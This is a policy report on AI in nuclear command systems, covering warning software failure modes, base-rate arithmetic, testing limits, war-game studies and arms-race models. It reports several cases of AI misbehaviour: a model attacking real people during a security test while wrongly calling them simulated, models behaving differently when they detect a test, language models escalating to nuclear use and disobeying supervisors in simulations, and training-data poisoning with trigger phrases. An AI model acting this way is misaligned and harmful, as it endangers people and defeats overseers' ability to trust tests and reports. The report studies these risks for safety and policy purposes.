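# AI in nuclear forces: national differences, first-mover incentives and verification

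## Nuclear command systems and the places where AI enters them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, people, procedures and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of its own nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 alone connects more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of the American system dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now replacing it.

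Computers have done part of the work of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) since the 1950s. Much of the software on offer today is artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data instead of following written instructions. It can fail in unfamiliar conditions, its outputs are hard to explain, and an opponent can mislead it. The parts of NC3 do very different jobs, so a state's reasons for using AI despite these weaknesses, and its rivals' ability to check a promise to hold back, depend a good deal on which part the software goes into.

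### Always and never

American officials sum up what they want from NC3 as the "always/never" rule. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), calls the "always" part positive control, the assurance that the forces will carry out a valid order whenever it comes, even during a nuclear attack. The "never" part is negative control, the assurance that nobody can use a weapon without such an order.

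Preventing unauthorised launches conflicts with ensuring that genuine orders are carried out. A rule that two people must act together, or a lock that needs a code from higher command, makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also adds a point at which a genuine order can stall because an officer is dead or a communications link is down. A state can instead hand out codes in advance so that its forces could still fire if they lost contact with the capital, but then more people are able to fire without orders. Hays describes the electronic locks on American warheads as friction added deliberately to slow things down, and observes that this may conflict with software tuned for speed.

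Short missile flight times leave leaders little time to decide how to respond. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) estimate that a Russian or Chinese intercontinental missile would detonate in the United States roughly 30 minutes after launch. Forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out a retaliatory order once they receive it. That leaves 15 to 25 minutes to detect the attack, identify it, reach the leader, confer and decide. A submarine-launched missile could arrive much sooner.

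### Three kinds of software

"AI" covers programs that work in quite different ways, and some of the disagreement over whether AI is already in nuclear command arises because writers mean different kinds of program.

In rule-based software, engineers write the instructions, such as a rule that raises an alert when a heat signal exceeds a set brightness and follows a certain type of path. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can in principle trace every step between them. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), missile early warning relies on software of this type, which passes its results to human operators for confirmation. Its predecessors include an American network of the late 1950s that combined radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters towards them.

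Developers train a machine-learning classifier on many examples, say of missile launches and of things that resemble them, rather than writing rules for it. A training procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the program sorts the examples correctly, and the program then applies those numbers to new data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) points out that everything the program has learned is in these numbers, and that a person who examines them generally cannot translate them into rules.

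Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are also built with machine learning, but they generate text instead of picking a category. This makes them useful for writing summaries, plans and arguments, but harder to score, because there is no correct answer to check a draft war plan against.

Participants in a February 2025 workshop, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), understood that the United States uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces and is probably exploring machine learning. They could not tell whether it was considering generative models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI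 directly into NC3. But he also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, promising to use machine learning to speed up decisions. Shanahan's statement makes most sense if it refers only to newer software in the formal chain of decision, which would still allow many uses of AI outside that chain.

### From sensor to launch

The American sequence is the best documented. Other states organize theirs differently (India and Pakistan, for instance, place the decision under councils led by their prime ministers), but all need some process for getting from a signal to an order.

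Nuclear command begins with detecting an attack. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars track the missiles themselves. Software raises an alert when a signal crosses a preset threshold. According to Saltini and colleagues, American rules call for two independent types of sensor to agree, which guards against a fault in one of them, though Hays thinks satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Classifiers are well suited to this task. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.

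Next, officers in command centres have to assess whether the signals amount to an attack. They do this in a series of scripted conferences that bring in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. AI can help with data fusion, which merges many feeds into one picture. Mishra and Reiner describe a system called Pathfinder that does this with more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Before Pathfinder, the data stayed in separate systems.

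Sensor fusion has a limit, however, as an incident in November 1979 shows. A training tape got into a live American warning computer, which then indicated a Soviet missile attack. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, but Hays notes that it did not escalate to a missile attack conference, the stage that coordinates a response. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, since a realistic training tape contains just what the sensors would report. That may be slightly overstated, because the radars and satellites had themselves detected nothing. A program connected directly to each of them might have caught the mistake, but one that relied on the contaminated computer for its data could not have.

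If the warning is judged credible, the leader needs advice. Strategic Command keeps a library of pre-planned strikes that it can adapt to the crisis, and existing software sets out options and their consequences. Newer tools could re-rank targets as intelligence arrives, and a language model could condense reports, draft options or play the adversary. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Shanahan worries that an analyst could use a language model for a non-nuclear assessment that then feeds into nuclear planning without senior leaders knowing that a model was involved. He wants officials to disclose any such use.

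In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. He proves his identity with codes from a card and picks an option. Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed giving this decision to a computer. The closest thing to an exception is a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, which called for an American "dead hand", an AI-based command system that would make up for shrinking warning times. The article, which McDonnell and colleagues discuss, drew immediate criticism.

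The Pentagon's command centre then turns a presidential order into a short encrypted message and sends it to the forces by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio from aircraft to submerged submarines. AI could find a way around jammed or broken links faster than any operator, but Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation.

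At the launch site, crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also need a code to open the electronic lock. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but ballistic missiles cannot. AI could also be used in flight. McDonnell and colleagues discuss weapons that find their own way through defences after an authorised launch, and software that recognises the target during the final approach. Hruby, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, identifies NC3 and autonomous nuclear-weapon systems as the two most likely uses of AI in this field. If better guidance allows a smaller warhead with less fallout to achieve the same military aim, a leader may find it easier to use one.

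### Second strikes and warning

The danger of an error in this chain depends on the forces it controls. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A disarming strike aims to remove that capability by destroying the weapons, or the leaders and communication links that control them, before the victim can use them. States usually rely on submarines to protect against such a strike, because an attacker must find them before it can destroy them.

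A government that is confident its submarines would survive an attack can wait when a warning is doubtful. One that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Under that policy, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Lin notes that a country could lower this risk without changing its software by giving up the silo-based missiles it would feel pressure to fire early. Hays lists three possible US policies (launching on warning, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack) and says that Washington deliberately keeps adversaries unsure which one it would follow.

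AI can upset this balance from outside NC3. Lin and Shanahan both discuss a rival combining AI with better sensors to track submarines, and Shanahan adds mobile missile launchers. The state being tracked might lose confidence in its second strike and look for faster ways to respond, even if neither side had put AI into its command system. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists AI's effect on the balance between offence and defence as one of three factors that set the level of risk, along with whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure and what role people play.

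### People and the loop

Writers usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

The difference between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop matters greatly for a launch order. If the responsible officer is dead, confused or cut off, an in-the-loop system does nothing and an on-the-loop system fires. American officers have not always distinguished the two. TWZ's *This is how the military wants AI to help control America's nuclear arsenal* reports officials insisting that people must be "in or at least on the loop", while ruling out letting a machine alone decide on nuclear use. The looser wording may do no harm for routing messages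 or scheduling repairs.

Even a strict rule that a human must make the final decision can fail to ensure meaningful control. Lin imagines a command chain that runs without people from the satellites to a high-confidence recommendation for the leader. A human is still in the loop because the leader decides, but his only information comes from the machine. People also tend to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but such a promise means little unless it specifies which steps before the decision it covers.

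### Testing and verification

In this report, "testing" means a state's own effort to find out whether its system works as intended, while "verification" is how one state finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. The two are easy to confuse, partly because engineers use the phrase "verification and validation" for the first.

American nuclear systems undergo especially demanding testing. Hays explains that the main warning satellites hold a formal certification meant to ensure that they introduce no error or ambiguity into the chain of command, even under attack. This process suits a closed system that engineers can examine from end to end, but it works less well when the data come from a shifting mix of military and commercial satellites, or when AI merges the data. Hays finds that deployment is moving faster than work to resolve these problems.

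Rivals learn nothing from any of this. A state could test its warning software thoroughly but in secret, and its opponents would be as nervous as before. An inspector might confirm that an officer signs off on every alert without learning whether the software behind it works well. Lin doubts that inspectors could even check a limit on AI. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines under construction but not code, and a state determined to cheat could disguise what a program is for.

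### What a state might gain

Governments still have respectable reasons to consider AI in nuclear command systems. It could give them earlier warning. McDonnell and colleagues note that at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, at least 36 hours passed between the flight that photographed Soviet forces on the island and senior officials hearing about it. Software that sorts images as they arrive could shorten such a delay. AI could also make warnings more accurate. Agahi suggests that it could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Hays adds that clearer data would leave time for a longer conference with more people in it.

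AI could also help outside the warning chain, by flagging a defective part before it goes into a weapon, helping to hide mobile launchers, or restoring communications after an attack. A leader who expects his forces to survive has less reason to launch them quickly. McDonnell and colleagues tentatively suggest an advisory tool designed to favour de-escalation, because President Kennedy had very few advisers arguing against military action in 1962 and the next president may have none.

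Nearly all of this is projection, since McDonnell and colleagues drew their list from existing literature and two day-long workshops, not from trials of working systems. The extra minutes are especially uncertain. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that quick machine analysis would encourage quick decisions, raising the tempo and using up the time saved. They also noted that a state can gain decision time in other ways, some possibly less risky, and they knew of no agreed American method for comparing those with AI.

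## How AI fails at warning and decision support

All of these gains depend on the software working properly in a nuclear crisis, where it will never have been used before. Machine learning is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, hard to interpret and vulnerable to deception. It can still be useful, and people in warning centres make mistakes too, but these weaknesses matter more in nuclear warning than in most other fields because real attacks are so rare.

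### Brittleness

Developers have no real examples of a large nuclear attack on which to train a classifier. They can collect data on missile tests, space launches and harmless sources of heat, but they have to simulate the attack itself, choosing how many missiles arrive, on what paths and with what decoys. A classifier trained on those simulations learns to recognise the attack its designers imagined, and an opponent planning a real one has a strong incentive to make it look different.

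Weather forecasting shows how a model can fail on events missing from its training data, because extreme storms do exist and researchers can withhold them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a forecasting model, FourCastNet, on weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version had the full record. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong storms could not forecast these accurately, but its average score would not have revealed the problem, because it forecast ordinary global weather about as well as the version with the full record.

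In a more hopeful part of the same experiment, the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin. The model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. By analogy, data from real missile tests might help a warning program recognise an attack, and so might simulations if they are realistic enough. But nobody can measure how realistic the simulations are without an attack to compare them with.

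### Opacity

An officer who gets an alarm from a warning program will want to know what caused it. Some explanation tools shade the parts of an image or signal that most affected the output. This can expose a crude mistake, such as an alarm triggered by sunlight reflecting off a cloud. The shading is less useful when the program relies on the right part of the image or signal, because a missile plume and a good imitation could produce the same shading. Many programs also give a confidence score based on how similar cases turned out in the training data, so the score is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when the officer most needs it.

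An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests that the reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An officer with only a few minutes to act on a model's written assessment would have trouble spotting such reasoning.

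Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for a later model, Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly a given state shaped what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to link a concrete choice by the model to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. This is progress on opacity, but the review happens after the model has acted, and someone still has to trust the judge's score. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) consider such methods still too immature to give conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept.

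Explanation tools are probably more useful to engineers before deployment, or to investigators after a false alarm, than to an officer during a warning conference. The officer may get more from a plain list of which sensors detected something and which did not.

### Adversarial vulnerability

A brittle classifier can fail by accident, but an opponent can also make it fail on purpose. Classifiers rely on statistical patterns in their data, including some that a person would not notice or would consider irrelevant. An opponent who finds such a pattern can sometimes change the classifier's answer by adding the pattern to an input or removing it, while a human observer sees little difference. In a warning system, this could hide a real launch or cause a false alarm.

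A rival would normally have no access to a classified model, but it could build a substitute and practise fooling that, since inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same job. The rival still couldn't be sure that those inputs would fool the real model during an attack, so deception is a poor basis for a disarming strike. The defender may still worry about it, because it can't rule out that the deception would work.

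Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model learns a hidden fault. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and added documents that taught each model to misbehave when it met a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This contradicts the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

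These were simple faults in models smaller than the leading ones. A military would also train a missile classifier on data it had collected and checked, not on the open web. The finding is more worrying for language models in staff work, because a defence ministry would probably start from a commercial model already trained on public text.

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that an opponent could also tamper with the live data fed to an AI system after training, and that keeping the system off the internet is not a complete defence. The Stuxnet attack reached Iranian centrifuge equipment that had no outside connection, and attackers can also get in through contractors. Wehsener and colleagues expect poisoned data to lead to either inadvertent escalation or paralysis. Paralysis may not require a successful attack, because leaders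 who know that someone could have corrupted the data have grounds to doubt a true warning.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a program with none of these problems could give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose it screens every suspicious event that the sensors pick up, and that one event in a million is an attack. Suppose also that it catches 99% of attacks and gives false alarms for only 0.1% of harmless events. Out of a million events, it will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also give about 1,000 false alarms. An officer who hears an alarm should therefore put the chance that it is real at about one in a thousand.

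The general formula is known as Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of events that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks that the program catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that set it off. Then:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With the numbers above, this is 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.001), or about 0.001. The inputs are invented, so it's worth testing how the result changes with them.

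| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The program catches every attack | About 1 in 1,000 |
| It misfires a tenth as often | About 1 in 100 |
| Two such detectors must agree, and their errors are unrelated | About 1 in 2 |
| Two must agree, but 1% of misfires have a cause that sets off both | About 1 in 12 |
| One event in 1,000 is an attack | About 1 in 2 |

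Catching more attacks barely changes the chance that an alarm is real, because nearly all alarms come from harmless events. Requiring two detectors to agree helps a great deal, which is a good argument for the American rule that two independent types of sensor should confirm an attack. But most of the benefit disappears if even a small share of errors affects both detectors. This is a reason to be cautious about AI that merges data from many sensors. If satellite and radar data pass through the same program before anyone sees them, a fault in that program can make them appear to agree.

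The last row of the table is about politics more than technology. An attack is more likely during a severe crisis, so the same alarm is more credible then. People routinely use this kind of background knowledge, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he judged that a warning of just a few missiles made no sense as an American first strike. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether they are a threat.

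Engineers could try to feed that context into the program, but nobody knows the right value of *p*, because there is no record of past attacks to estimate it from. A frightened leader might set it much too high. A crisis could also raise the misfire rate, because forces move, exercises look threatening and someone may be jamming the sensors.

### What testing can establish

In the example, the misfire rate would have to fall to about one in a million for an alarm from a single detector to be as likely real as false. A state would find it very hard to show that its program misfired that rarely.

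Suppose engineers run *n* independent trials and see no errors. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of that result is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand error-free trials therefore show only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one error occurs.

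A state might be able to measure how often new warning software raises false alarms. Sensors pick up harmless events all the time, so the state could run the new software silently alongside the old for years and count its mistakes. It cannot measure missed attacks this way because there are no real attacks to test against. A computer could run 3 million simulated attacks fairly quickly, but the measured failure rate would apply to real attacks only if the simulations were representative of them.

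Peacetime data have a milder version of the same problem, since they may not represent the unusual events of a crisis. If engineers retrain the program after a mistake, the earlier trials, strictly speaking, tested a different program.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are even harder to test, because a question such as how an opponent will respond to a threat often has no agreed answer. One approach is to observe what they do in a simulated crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this at King's College London with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

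On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne also built in accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of being replaced with something more extreme, and only the side that had the accident would know.

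At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets, short of all-out war) in 95% of the games. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2's choices up to the top of the scale. No model picked one of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. Threats didn't work very well, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

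The 95% figure refers to two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for threats in the headline and for tactical use in a quotation from Payne. Both results come from the paper, which reports nuclear signals by both sides in 95% of games and tactical use in 95%. Some of the games counted under tactical use may have involved a severe threat but no nuclear strike, because Payne ranks actions on a numerical scale and counts everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards as crossing the threshold, and two of the higher actions are threats to attack cities.

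The rules and instructions also encouraged escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model trying to win had little reason to concede anything. In one scenario, the model was told that an enemy attack was imminent, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. The scoring ignored millions of deaths that real leaders would care about. Because no humans played the same games, it's hard to know how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from the rules.

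Other simulations suggest that the rules are not the whole explanation. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five language models tested showed some escalation, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare. They also describe a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. These results make it fairly believable that language models tend to escalate, but they give much less support to the idea that a model would use nuclear weapons in 95% of real crises.

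The number of games is also small. Claude never chose all-out war, but it played a leader only 14 times. By the same reasoning as for the warning program, zero cases in 14 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

Payne's most useful result for anyone testing these systems may be how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the scenario. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of the six games without a deadline and lost all six, but it crossed the threshold in all eight games with a deadline and won six. This is another kind of brittleness, because a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have thought the model cautious. The deadline may not be the only cause, since the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent attack. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

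In practice, a language model would be more likely to advise a leader, for instance by predicting the other side's actions, and Payne's simulations are more directly relevant to that role. The models' forecasts were often good, but between 6 and 11% of them, depending on the model, badly underestimated the opponent's next action. In one game, Gemini's assessment mentioned that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but Gemini predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and an accident turned that into all-out war.

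### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of tests is that some language models now often recognise them. In Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test seemed to affect a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results. Monitoring models in use is not an easy substitute for testing them, because several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

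A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will look safer than it is. In a war game, a model might instead be more reckless than it would be in a real crisis, because nothing real is at stake. Payne's war game used fictional states called Alpha and Beta, so a reader could easily dismiss its nuclear strikes for this reason.

The incident at AISI is a reason not to dismiss bad behaviour in simulations. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a simulation, and a model that made the same mistake in a real crisis could repeat behaviour that seemed harmless in a game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This seems right, but good behaviour is still weak evidence of safety when the model may have recognised the test, a problem that doesn't arise with a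 classifier that sorts heat signals.

### Whether a person would catch the error

Many people would rely on a human to check the output, but how well that works depends partly on how strong automation bias is. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

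The least experienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists had the scan in front of them throughout and could have ignored the suggestion.

Experience helped the radiologists, but not enough. A warning officer is worse off in one respect, because no officer has seen a real nuclear attack, whereas an experienced radiologist has seen many real tumours. But the officer may be better off in having colleagues to consult and rules that require confirmation.

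Agahi also cites the 2026 war in Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, and a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi treats the case as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. It is weaker evidence of automation bias than an experiment would be, because bad intelligence can lead to such a strike with or without AI.

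People can also trust machines too little. Wehsener and colleagues found that players in a tabletop exercise on nuclear command had more confidence in advice from humans than from machines. The researchers were unsure whether this came from unfamiliarity with AI and thought the distrust might eventually fade. The two findings may be consistent, since the radiologists had just watched the system get 10 scans right in a row, and officers who work with a reliable program for years could come to depend on it in a similar way. Distrust is also risky, because an officer who ignores a program that correctly identifies a missile track as false could escalate for no reason.

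In the warning program example, an officer who rejected half of the false alarms and none of the real ones would raise the chance that a remaining alarm was real from one in 1,000 to one in 500. To reach even odds, the officer would have to reject 999 out of every 1,000 false alarms. That takes separate evidence, such as a radar that feeds its data to the officer directly, and enough time to wait for it. Nobody could do it just by studying the program's output more closely. An officer who has only a merged picture and a confidence score can do little more than agree with the machine or guess.

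## Whether being first pays, and how a race lowers safety

A government that knows about these weaknesses could wait until engineers make the software more reliable. It might not wait if it expects a rival to deploy first and gain a first-mover advantage, meaning a lead that latecomers can't easily overcome. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely how a race for such an advantage makes competitors less careful, but it is much less clear that nuclear-armed states using AI are in that kind of race.

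### A race with a single prize

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They thought the model would also suit other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

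The winner then switches its system on. With probability *s* the system works, the winner gets a payoff of 1, and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by some gap. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − gap. That is also the chance that the laggard's system would then work, so overtaking is worth about *s* − gap. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The laggard will therefore overtake only if:

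*s* − gap > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* × *e* > gap

The leader can keep its lead at any safety level up to gap ÷ *e*. It has no reason to go lower, because extra risk gains it nothing once it is winning. So in equilibrium:

leader's safety = min(1, gap ÷ *e*)

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same result as a special case of a more general model. It also gives the laggard's choice of safety, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's. The laggard's score then equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

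With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.3. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. In the worst case, two hostile rivals have no gap between them and the leader's safety falls to zero.

### Why more information can raise the danger

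Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They draw each capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides most races and cutting corners gains little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
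|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0% | 16% | 19% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Learning the rival's capability as well as one's own usually raises the danger further or leaves it unchanged, but lowers it in the third row.

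A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so when the winner is dangerous, both teams were usually weak. When both capabilities are public, the teams cut corners whenever they are closely matched, even if both are strong. Public information helps in the third row because rivals who don't dislike each other much often discover that the gap between them is too wide for cutting corners to be worthwhile.

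In this model, the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, with a "decisiveness" setting for how much a lead improves the odds. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states are careful. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

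Adding competitors can also raise the danger. In the second row of the table, a third team raises it from 42% to 53% when all capabilities are public. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a related model of AI companies, in which firms race once the number of competitors passes a threshold, even though they should expect success to leave them worse off. The United States, Russia and China make three competitors, but nobody has measured the threshold for states.

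### How well the model fits nuclear forces

In the model, a disaster leaves everyone with 0, so it hurts a state as much as its rival. A state that is behind will still race and risk a disaster if it dislikes losing enough.

The model may even understate the danger, because in it only the winner switches on its system. Two nuclear powers could run AI in their warning centres at the same time, and an error in either could start a war. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, the danger rises, because a state that cuts its own precautions keeps the whole gain in its chance of winning while overall safety falls by only part of the cut. In the version where states don't know their own capability, at full enmity, giving both sides' precautions equal weight halves the safety that each chooses, unless safety was already at the cap.

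The assumption of a single prize fits AI in nuclear forces less well. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race needs a defined end, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans at every mental task, the end would be a lead big enough to dominate every other country. Improving missile-warning software has no such end, because the side with the worse version this year can improve it next year.

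Subtracting safety from capability is also a problem. A warning program that produces a thousand false alarms for every real one is both unsafe and bad at warning, so a state gains nothing by deploying it first. The trade-off makes more sense as one between more testing and earlier delivery.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

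Both of these firms can gain from racing, because profits rise when both advance. Suppose racing raises each firm's profits by 5% a year, and keeping pace with safety research raises them by 3%. Under the paper's formulas, racing is better for both firms as long as the added risk of disaster is equivalent to less than 2% a year. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the threshold for nuclear forces is probably much lower, because military gains come mostly at the rival's expense and largely cancel out when both sides advance.

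In this model, unlike the 2013 one, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can hide new capabilities for a while and build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Each team in the 2013 model chooses once and never gets to respond, so it uses information mostly to judge whether cutting corners is worthwhile. In a continuing rivalry, each side can also use information to see that the other is holding back. Nuclear rivalry is a continuing one, so the 2013 result is a poor argument for keeping military AI secret.

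### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side wants to do what the other does, so it will hold back if it trusts the other to hold back, and race if it doesn't. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who will each go after a hare if they doubt the others.

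Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with these payoffs for each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

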